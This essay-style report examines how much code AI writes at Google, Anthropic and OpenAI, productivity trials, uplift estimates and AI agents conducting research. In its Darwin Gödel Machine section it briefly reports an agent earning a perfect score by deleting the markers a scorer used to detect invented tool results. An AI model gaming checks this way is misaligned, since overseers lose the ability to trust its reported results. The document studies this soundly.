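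Anthropic instead measures the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude, which it puts at more than 80 per cent. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code, much of which never becomes part of the product. Anthropic calls the lower figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and because automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the rest. It doesn't explain how it counts lines that Claude wrote and an engineer then changed. Infobae makes a similar complaint about the September figure, because the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution" or show how much of the code reaches production without human changes.

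A company can truthfully report very different figures for AI's share of its code, depending on what it counts. In a hypothetical week, a team at a small company merges 10,000 lines, of which agents wrote 6,000, people typed 2,000 and an ordinary code generator with no language model produced 2,000. AI wrote 60 per cent of the merged lines, or 75 per cent if the team excludes the generator's. Agents also wrote 29,000 lines of throwaway scripts that week and people wrote 1,000, which brings AI's share of all the code to 88 per cent. The merged lines arrived in fifty changes, and agents contributed to forty-five of them, so AI "authored or co-authored" 90 per cent of the changes.

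The real figures differ in the same ways:

| Figure | Unit | Code included | Treatment of human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's completion tool, March 2025: 28.7% or 70.6% | Characters | Text entered in the editor | Corrections count as typing |
| Google, April 2026: 75% | Not stated | All new code | Engineers approve the code; edits not stated |
| OpenAI, April 2026: about 80% | Not stated | The company's code | Co-authored code counts |
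| Anthropic, May 2026: over 80% | Lines | Code merged to production | Not stated |
| Anthropic, September 2026: over 90% | "Contributions" | The company's codebase | Not stated |

We therefore can't infer from a gap of five or ten points between two companies which of them relies more on AI. A rise within one company is better evidence, as long as the counting rule stays the same. Google's rise from a quarter to three quarters in eighteen months is too large to be explained by definitions alone. The last ten points of Anthropic's rise are less certain, because the company switched from counting lines to counting contributions between May and September.

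A high share also doesn't mean that a company is at the frontier. Yandex, a Russian search company not usually counted among the leading AI developers, reported that its engineers created 90 per cent of their new lines of code with the help of AI in November 2026, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*. That is about the same share as Anthropic's. Any company can buy or download a good coding agent, so the share shows how widely a company has adopted such tools but is little evidence of whether it could build the next one.

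### Amodei's forecast

On 10 March 2025, two weeks after the preview of Claude Code, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He predicted a world, in three to six months, where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and said that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He also said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether the design was secure.

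Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all code everywhere, and on that reading he was far off. No one measures AI's share across the industry, but the software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42 per cent of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

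The forecast did better at Anthropic itself, though it was still late. After six months, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In a later conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this as applying to many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published a little over seven months after the forecast, estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code. Only by including scripts that people run once did the estimate come closer to 90 per cent. (Redwood relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff, so outsiders can't check this.)

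Redwood expected the forecast to come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it. By Anthropic's cautious count, AI was writing more than 80 per cent of merged lines after fourteen months, and by its count of contributions, AI's share was above 90 per cent after eighteen. Amodei was right about the direction, but by the official figures Anthropic took about three times his upper limit of six months. His qualification has been more accurate than his timing, since people at Anthropic still choose the goals.

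### A model "instrumental in creating itself"

OpenAI made the boldest claim of any developer, though it gave no percentage. Its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published on 5 February 2026, described the coding model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". A developer produces many early versions of a model before releasing one, and OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to work on later ones.

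Researchers used the model to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns throughout training and propose fixes. It also built applications that helped them see how its behaviour differed from that of earlier models. Engineers used it to find bugs in the harness and to adjust the number of chips as traffic rose and fell. When one researcher wanted to know how much more the model was getting done in each turn, the model devised simple text-matching rules, ran them over the logs of all the test sessions and wrote a report.

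Some headlines turned this into "Codex built itself". Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called that an overstatement and pointed out that other software companies were already using AI for similar work, such as managing deployments, debugging and handling test results. OpenAI didn't claim that the model had chosen its own training method or decided what kind of model to become, and it gave no estimate of how much longer the project would have taken without the model. The announcement is good evidence that AI had made researchers more productive and carried out some small pieces of analysis, but it is no evidence of a closed loop.

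### Looking for a moment of arrival

The earliest point at which someone might have sounded an alarm about AI writing the code for its successors is the summer of 2021, when Codex and Copilot brought a language model into programmers' everyday work. That date fits Tegmark's rule against teaching AI to code. But programmers still had to choose each suggestion and fit it into a program, and AI then contributed little to AI research.

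The date when AI began writing more than half of a company's code depends on how the code is counted. Google reached half in June 2024 if we leave out pasted text, but in autumn 2025 by Pichai's count. Anthropic probably reached it around October 2025, if Redwood's estimate is right.

Another possible test is whether AI matches human programmers. Daniel O'Connell, co-founder of the AI testing firm EquiStamp, says that in November 2025 Claude Code became as good as an average programmer at most tasks. In the same interview, for Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, he says "there's no single point", only more and more places where computers generate all the code. His date is one expert's impression, and someone who worked on harder problems would have picked a later one.

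Anthropic's internal records suggest that its agents' combined working hours passed those of its human staff for the first time in March 2026, Business Today reports. But an hour of an agent's time has no fixed value, and a company can add hours by starting more agents. The records also suggest that in April, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at customer prices, first exceeded the company's spending on staff, excluding stock. That comparison depends on Anthropic's own price list, so a price cut could have delayed the crossing without any change in the work.

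February 2025 is the best candidate for the turning point, because the release of Claude Code changed what AI did as well as how much of it. A model that runs its own code can find its own mistakes, and most of the later growth depended on that. The amount of code merged per engineer at Anthropic had been flat for four years before it began to rise in 2025, which the company attributes to AI moving from suggesting code to running it. But the amount turned upwards again in 2026, when agents began to work alone for longer, so this measure gives two possible dates. Claude was also still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code when Claude Code came out, and it took more than a year of further data to show how much had changed.

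## Does more code mean faster research?

By the second quarter of 2026, engineers at Anthropic were each merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This rise in output doesn't by itself establish uplift or acceleration. A company could produce eight times as much code while its researchers get twice as much done and its models improve only slightly faster.

### The case for calling it a tool

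People have handed parts of programming to machines since the 1950s. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the chip, and can turn one line into dozens of instructions. For decades, machines have written nearly all of the code that computers actually run. Compilers made programmers far more productive, but no intelligence explosion followed, because people still had to work out what each program should do. A coding agent might just be the next step, a compiler that takes English instead of a programming language.

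When code takes less effort to write, people also write code that wouldn't have been worth the effort before. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate lots of very low-value code. One reader objected that if the count covers only merged code, the quality of that code would have to have fallen a lot for this to be true. But code can be correct and pass review and still not matter much, such as a neat data display that nobody needed.

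Some evidence for this view comes from outside the AI companies. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated functions (small self-contained pieces of a program) and ran it on more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the US, and that this had raised developers' quarterly output of code by only 3.6 per cent. Python is the main language of AI research. The study came out in January 2026, too early to cover that year's stronger agents, but it shows that AI's share of new code can be much larger than the resulting gain in output.

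### The bottleneck formula

The tooling view also has Amdahl's law behind it. If AI makes a fraction *f* of a project *s* times faster, that part takes *f*/*s* of the old total time and the rest still takes 1 − *f*, so the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. If coding takes 30 hours of a 100-hour project and becomes ten times faster, those 30 hours shrink to 3. The project takes 73 hours, so it is about 1.37 times faster. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take 70 hours, a gain of 1.43 times. Going from tenfold to infinitely fast coding saves only three more hours.

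The limit of 1.43 applies only if AI speeds up coding alone. Suppose another 40 of the 100 hours go to setting up, running and analysing experiments, and AI makes that work four times faster. The project then takes 3 + 10 + 30 = 43 hours, which is 2.3 times faster. If half of the 40 hours is spent waiting for chips, AI speeds up only the other half, and the project takes 58 hours, or 1.7 times faster. The overall speedup can therefore depend more on how many kinds of work AI takes on than on how fast it codes.

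The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same projects in the same way. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Counting those four years as time saved would greatly overstate the gain, because nobody was going to spend four years on the job. The fixes were presumably worth at least the time the engineer spent supervising them, and probably much less than four years of work.

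A researcher can also use quickly written code in place of some of her slower work. Instead of thinking for a day about which of two designs is better, she can have agents build both and compare them. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and the bottleneck formula holds exactly. The higher σ is, the more extra code can make up for work that is still slow. Much of the disagreement over whether AI coding is "just a tool" is about the value of σ in AI research.

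### What the trials and field studies found

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early trial of GitHub Copilot in which programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot were 56 per cent faster. But the task was short and self-contained, and public code contains many similar servers for a model to learn from.

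Two years later, METR ran a randomised trial using real work, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do, which took about two hours each on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, producing more code with AI would not by itself count as higher productivity.

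When the developers could use AI, they produced 47 per cent more lines of code relative to the expected length of the task, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer. They had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. Screen recordings showed that they spent less time coding and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions.

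This result is now mostly of historical interest. The models dated from before coding agents were widely used, and the setting suited people unusually well because the developers knew their projects intimately. The confidence interval for the increase in working time was wide, from 2 to 39 per cent. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured times still matters.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported that tasks with AI took 18 per cent less time for the returning developers (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and 4 per cent less for the new ones (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers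 said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Such trials get harder to run as the tools improve, because the developers who gain most are the least willing to give them up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to take part. Some did unrelated work while their agents ran, which made their recorded hours a less reliable measure of the time a task took.

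Researchers can instead follow what happens when a company adopts AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored, which is close to the share of code written by AI at Anthropic.

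The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Output was also rising for reasons other than AI, so the study compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month whose use of AI hadn't changed. Its preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers gained about 12 per cent when they first adopted AI, then more as they used it, though productive people may also use AI more. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though the study argues that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

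The developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company reversed changes no more often than before, which is mildly reassuring, though that figure wouldn't capture slower kinds of damage. Review does catch problems that tests miss. According to its *Notes*, METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

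He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. Anthropic could still exceed it. The gain was 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so most of its code is probably closer to the newer kind.

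Pull requests are still a long way from finished software. In a paper dated May 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer a year earlier. (Demirer had also worked on the 2023 Copilot trial.) Developers who adopted autocomplete and both interactive and autonomous agents produced:

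| Stage of the work | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage because people still have to review, combine and finish what AI produces. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* points out that the last figure leaves out any effect of autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. The paper also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them.

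From this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code arriving at a stage and the human effort there, which means extra code is a poor replacement for effort. Suppose 1 per cent more code would initially raise the stage's output by half a per cent. By the paper's formula, even unlimited code would then raise that output by only 26 per cent if human effort there stayed the same.

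This is the best evidence for the tooling view, but software releases are an imperfect proxy for research results. An experimental script can answer an important question in one run and never be released to customers. The data also come mainly from public projects and include little software that companies build for their own use. AI research does have similar later stages, since someone has to check a promising result, test it at a larger scale and incorporate it into the next model. We don't know whether those stages slow research as much as they slow releases.

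### Eight times the code at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff reported larger gains than the field studies found in pull requests or releases. In March 2026, the company asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with using no AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, so jobs like the four-year clean-up shouldn't count. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds large gains plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that developers overestimate what AI does for them.

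Redwood Research points out that a fourfold uplift, taken literally, could mean Anthropic gains as much from AI as it would if all its technical staff did four hours' work in every hour without burning out. A gain that large would very likely have had a more visible effect on the company's progress. In a separate survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

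In a July 2026 note titled *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate uplift from the amount of code rather than from self-reports (Kwa, 2026). Kwa points out that the bottleneck formula limits how much code output can rise. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instant, she could finish at most twice as many projects, so she would write at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise would be impossible under the formula, so either the new code isn't equivalent to the old, or researchers can use code in place of other work more easily than the formula allows.

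Kwa's main calculation assumes that a new line is worth as much as an old one. In the simplest model, called Cobb-Douglas, σ is 1 and

*U* = *M*^*β*

where *U* is the uplift, *M* is the rise in code and *β* is the share of time that coding took before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, about 2.83. Kwa then varies σ and works out how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times the code:

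| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so coding must have become very fast to produce eight times as much, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. How well the effects cancel depends on *M*. Near σ = 1, the change in uplift is proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, which is close to zero when *M* is eight because it is exactly zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.39.

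The result is much more sensitive to *β*. The cube root of 8 is 2, so in the simplest model, uplift exceeds 2 only if coding previously took more than a third of researchers' time. With the 30 per cent from the earlier example, uplift is 1.87. Kwa set *β* at 50 per cent because that was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary *β*.

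The assumption about the value of each line is also shaky. Using data from METR's first trial, Kwa estimates very roughly that AI-assisted developers write 1.83 times as many lines for a comparable task. That would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4 times. If we also allow for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift would be between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the rise, because code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and it reached 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters.

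Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's first trial, was less convinced. In a comment that Kwa reproduces, Rush supposes that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value. The real rise in code output would then be closer to 2.5 times, and Kwa's simplest formula would give an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. The uplift could be higher if AI also helps with other work. A 1.3-fold speed-up there would raise the simplest estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

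Kwa's argument is also hard to reconcile with the GitHub study. With the study's elasticity of 0.25, Kwa's equations imply that coding at Anthropic has become about 270 times faster and that researchers spend less than 2 per cent of their time on it, which isn't believable. The two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing, so AI research may allow far more substitution than public software does. If it doesn't, much of the extra code must be worth little. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after AI. For the spring of 2026, an uplift of 1.5 to 2.5 fits the evidence better than the median answer of 4.

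### From uplift to acceleration

An uplift of two would not make models improve twice as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed-up of progress = (speed-up of research labour)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up progress 1.77 times, and an uplift of 1.6 speeds it up only about 1.3 times. Doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. Producing eight times as much code is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the pace of the company's progress. Two months earlier, Amodei estimated the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20 per cent, up from about 5 per cent six months before.

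The exponents are uncertain, and one formula is unlikely to fit every kind of research. But even a modest speed-up matters more in AI research than at most software companies, because AI researchers are also building the next coding agent. Compilers also helped people write better compilers, but they didn't become able to run those people's experiments. The view that AI is another programming tool describes the coding models of 2025 well, but it becomes weaker as AI takes on more of the work that used to slow research down.

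Progress can also accelerate without help from AI. Kwa says that compute is tripling every year, which under the same formula speeds up progress about 1.6 times a year even if researchers are no more productive. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, progress would be about five times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a factor of two. So when METR concluded in autumn 2026 that progress at Anthropic had sped up, it also had to ask how much of the increase came from AI.

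## AI that runs experiments and proposes ideas

When AI only speeds up coding, the rest of the work limits how much faster a research project can go. The project can speed up more if AI also runs the experiments, interprets the results and chooses what to try next. By the autumn of 2026, agents ran experiments well but were much less reliable at choosing them.

Their success depends largely on how easy the work is to check. In a survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues define an "evaluator" as anything that measures the quality of a piece of work, such as a proof checker, a set of tests, another model or a person. They found that self-improvement works best where the evaluator is most reliable, as in mathematics and programming, and worst where only the model itself checks its work.

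### Improving a score

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, needs people to supply a working program and an automatic way to score it. A language model reads some of the best versions so far and proposes changes. The system runs each changed program, scores it and keeps the promising ones as material for later proposals. Most proposals can fail without much loss, because scoring filters them out.

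Google used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. The system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also simplified an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming version of Google's AI chip. AlphaEvolve runs on the Gemini family of models, and it found a faster way to split up large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training. This made the operation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which implies that the operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time. A model had therefore slightly reduced the time needed to train its successors more than a year before the alarm of 2026.

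Anthropic runs a smaller test of the same ability on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests for correct results. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

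If the original program took an hour, the person's version would take 15 minutes, Opus 4's 20, and Mythos Preview's just over one. The company warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a speed-up of real training. Experts had already worked hard on Gemini's training code, for example, so Google considered a 23 per cent gain on one operation worth announcing. The test is better evidence that Claude has overtaken skilled people at this kind of task than that Anthropic can train its next model sooner.

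Reproducing published research also has a checkable answer. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a paper and has to rerun the code and confirm the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they could complete nearly all of the tasks. But in all of these tasks, a person had already decided what counted as success.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

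The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia introduced in 2025, applies a similar search to the agent itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests it instead.

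The system rewrites its harness, which includes the model's instructions, tools and memory, and the rules for when to stop. The loop works like this:

1. The system starts with an archive that contains one simple coding agent.
2. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. A model reads the record of a task that the agent failed and suggests a general improvement, and the agent edits its own code to make it.
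4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it still works.

The archive keeps mediocre agents too, because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a good descendant later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, the coding benchmark, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. It had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files and had begun trying several solutions and choosing among them.

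The underlying model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout. A harness is ordinary code, which an agent can edit in minutes and restore if the edit fails. Changing a model's parameters takes training, which costs far more per attempt, and the researchers could only use Claude through Anthropic's API in any case. Keeping the model fixed also made the result easier to interpret, since any improvement had to come from the harness. But it limits how far the process can go, because even the best harness can only use abilities the model already has.

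People also fixed the benchmarks and the procedure for choosing which agents to develop. The researchers reasoned that a better coding agent should also be better at editing itself, since that is a coding task too. Whether such gains compound is a separate question. In a side experiment, they asked the system to stop its agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem, by deleting the markers the scorer used to detect invented results.

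### Projects without a known answer

In April 2026, Anthropic published what it calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. The research question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

The study measured success as the share of a gap. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers:

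share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered roughly 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent. If the floor were a score of 60 and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached about 65 and the agents just over 79. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked for a total of 800 hours, and the compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

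Two people working forty-hour weeks would have spent about 80 hours on the problem, a tenth of the agents' time, so the comparison wasn't even. The result still shows that a company can buy a lot of research effort cheaply once it has a suitable problem. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic says their only meaningful role was setting the direction.

The agents' 97 per cent result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so Anthropic could not apply it directly to its next model. The agents may have found tricks that suited these particular models and data, since 800 hours of work towards a single score gave them many chances to do so. Larger models may also behave differently.

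It is also debatable how open-ended the project was. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) group it with AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine as work on tasks that a computer can score. They wanted to test the parts of research that a score leaves out, such as deciding what evidence would settle a question or recognising that an approach has failed.

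Some developers have tested AI-written papers by submitting them to conferences. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. But peer review at these conferences is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, twenty submissions would produce at least one acceptance 88 per cent of the time.

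Kirgis and colleagues instead took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. They gave each question to an agent, and researchers who had written the original papers reviewed its answers. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. One paper was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables of numbers has shifted beyond what the model can handle.

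Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credits for chips, and open web access. Both reviewers rejected the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on shifting data scored 1.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

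The problems began when those ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and ruled them all out within fourteen hours, using small experiments on artificial data. With more than a hundred hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no method of this kind would work instead of looking for a seventh approach. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

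Both agents could send their drafts to an AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but mixed them in with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

An attempt to improve the agents' harness failed in a similar way. After the pilot runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, to study the logs and rewrite the harness. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of them seemed to fix the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine could discard such changes because it tested them on a benchmark, but nobody has an automatic test for good research.

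Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't just report failure, which may have encouraged the negative findings. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. However, the team released most of its records, and when it gave the question about shifting data to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in its own harness, most of the same failures recurred. That agent had the opposite problem with money, spending its $3,000 in just over two days. The result is still specific to the models of mid-2026, and the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

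The weak-to-strong study can be reconciled with the two rejected papers because its agents always knew whether a change had helped. In the rejected papers, the agents had to decide for themselves what a good answer would look like, and they accepted weak ones.

Which result matters more for the pace of AI development depends on how much of that development resembles the first study. Anthropic argues that most of it does, because ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier work depends on open-ended research, and that the skills they tested may not be the ones holding progress back. If Anthropic is right, agents with mediocre judgement could still speed up research a great deal, but people would have to keep supplying problems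 with reliable scores, and finding such problems requires judgement.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tried to measure that judgement more directly. It looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had chosen a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. It then gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them suggest what to do next. A separate Claude, with access to how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

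Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Each figure is based on 129 moments, so chance alone could move it by about eight points in either direction. The models therefore probably improved, but by an uncertain amount.

The selection strongly favours the model, because the test includes only moments where the person is known to have chosen badly. A chess program tested only on positions where a grandmaster had blundered would look just as good, even if it weren't the stronger player.

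Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison. It ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong, mainly to check whether the judge was biased towards Claude, and the models' suggestions won about 20 per cent of the time. Choosing those moments favours the researcher, so neither figure shows how often a model would beat a researcher in ordinary work.

If one decision in ten were a detour, where the model wins 64 per cent of the time, and the rest were strong moves, where it wins 20 per cent, it would win about 24 per cent of the time overall. It would win half the time only if about two thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours. This calculation is crude, since the 20 per cent covers several models and many real decisions are neither bad nor especially good. Still, the 64 per cent doesn't mean Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's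 staff.

The test is more useful for comparing models, because they all faced the same 129 moments. A model that often spots a better path when a researcher is going wrong could give a valuable second opinion, even if its own choices are usually worse. Leaving it in charge would be riskier, because it would have to follow its own suggestions for many steps, as the agents in the rejected studies did for days.

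### Interns and automation levels

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly set goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced on schedule that it had reached the first goal.

OpenAI's definition of an intern covers only "well-defined" research tasks. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also had a clearly worded question, but a clearly worded question can still leave open what counts as a good answer. The definition fits the weak-to-strong study better. In OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' output, high-level planning was a minimal fraction, which suggests that people still did most of the work of defining tasks.

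The company both set this goal and judged that it had met it, so outsiders have to rely on its account. They had the same difficulty checking an earlier claim from July 2026, when OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not mention this in the 81-page system card, which describes the models' abilities and risks.

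Anthropic published a more detailed measure that September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, the research group that drew up the list of AI research tasks:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All of the work |
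| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up | Work as they did before |
| 2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of a task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| 4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
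| 5, "autonomous" | The whole task | Little or nothing |

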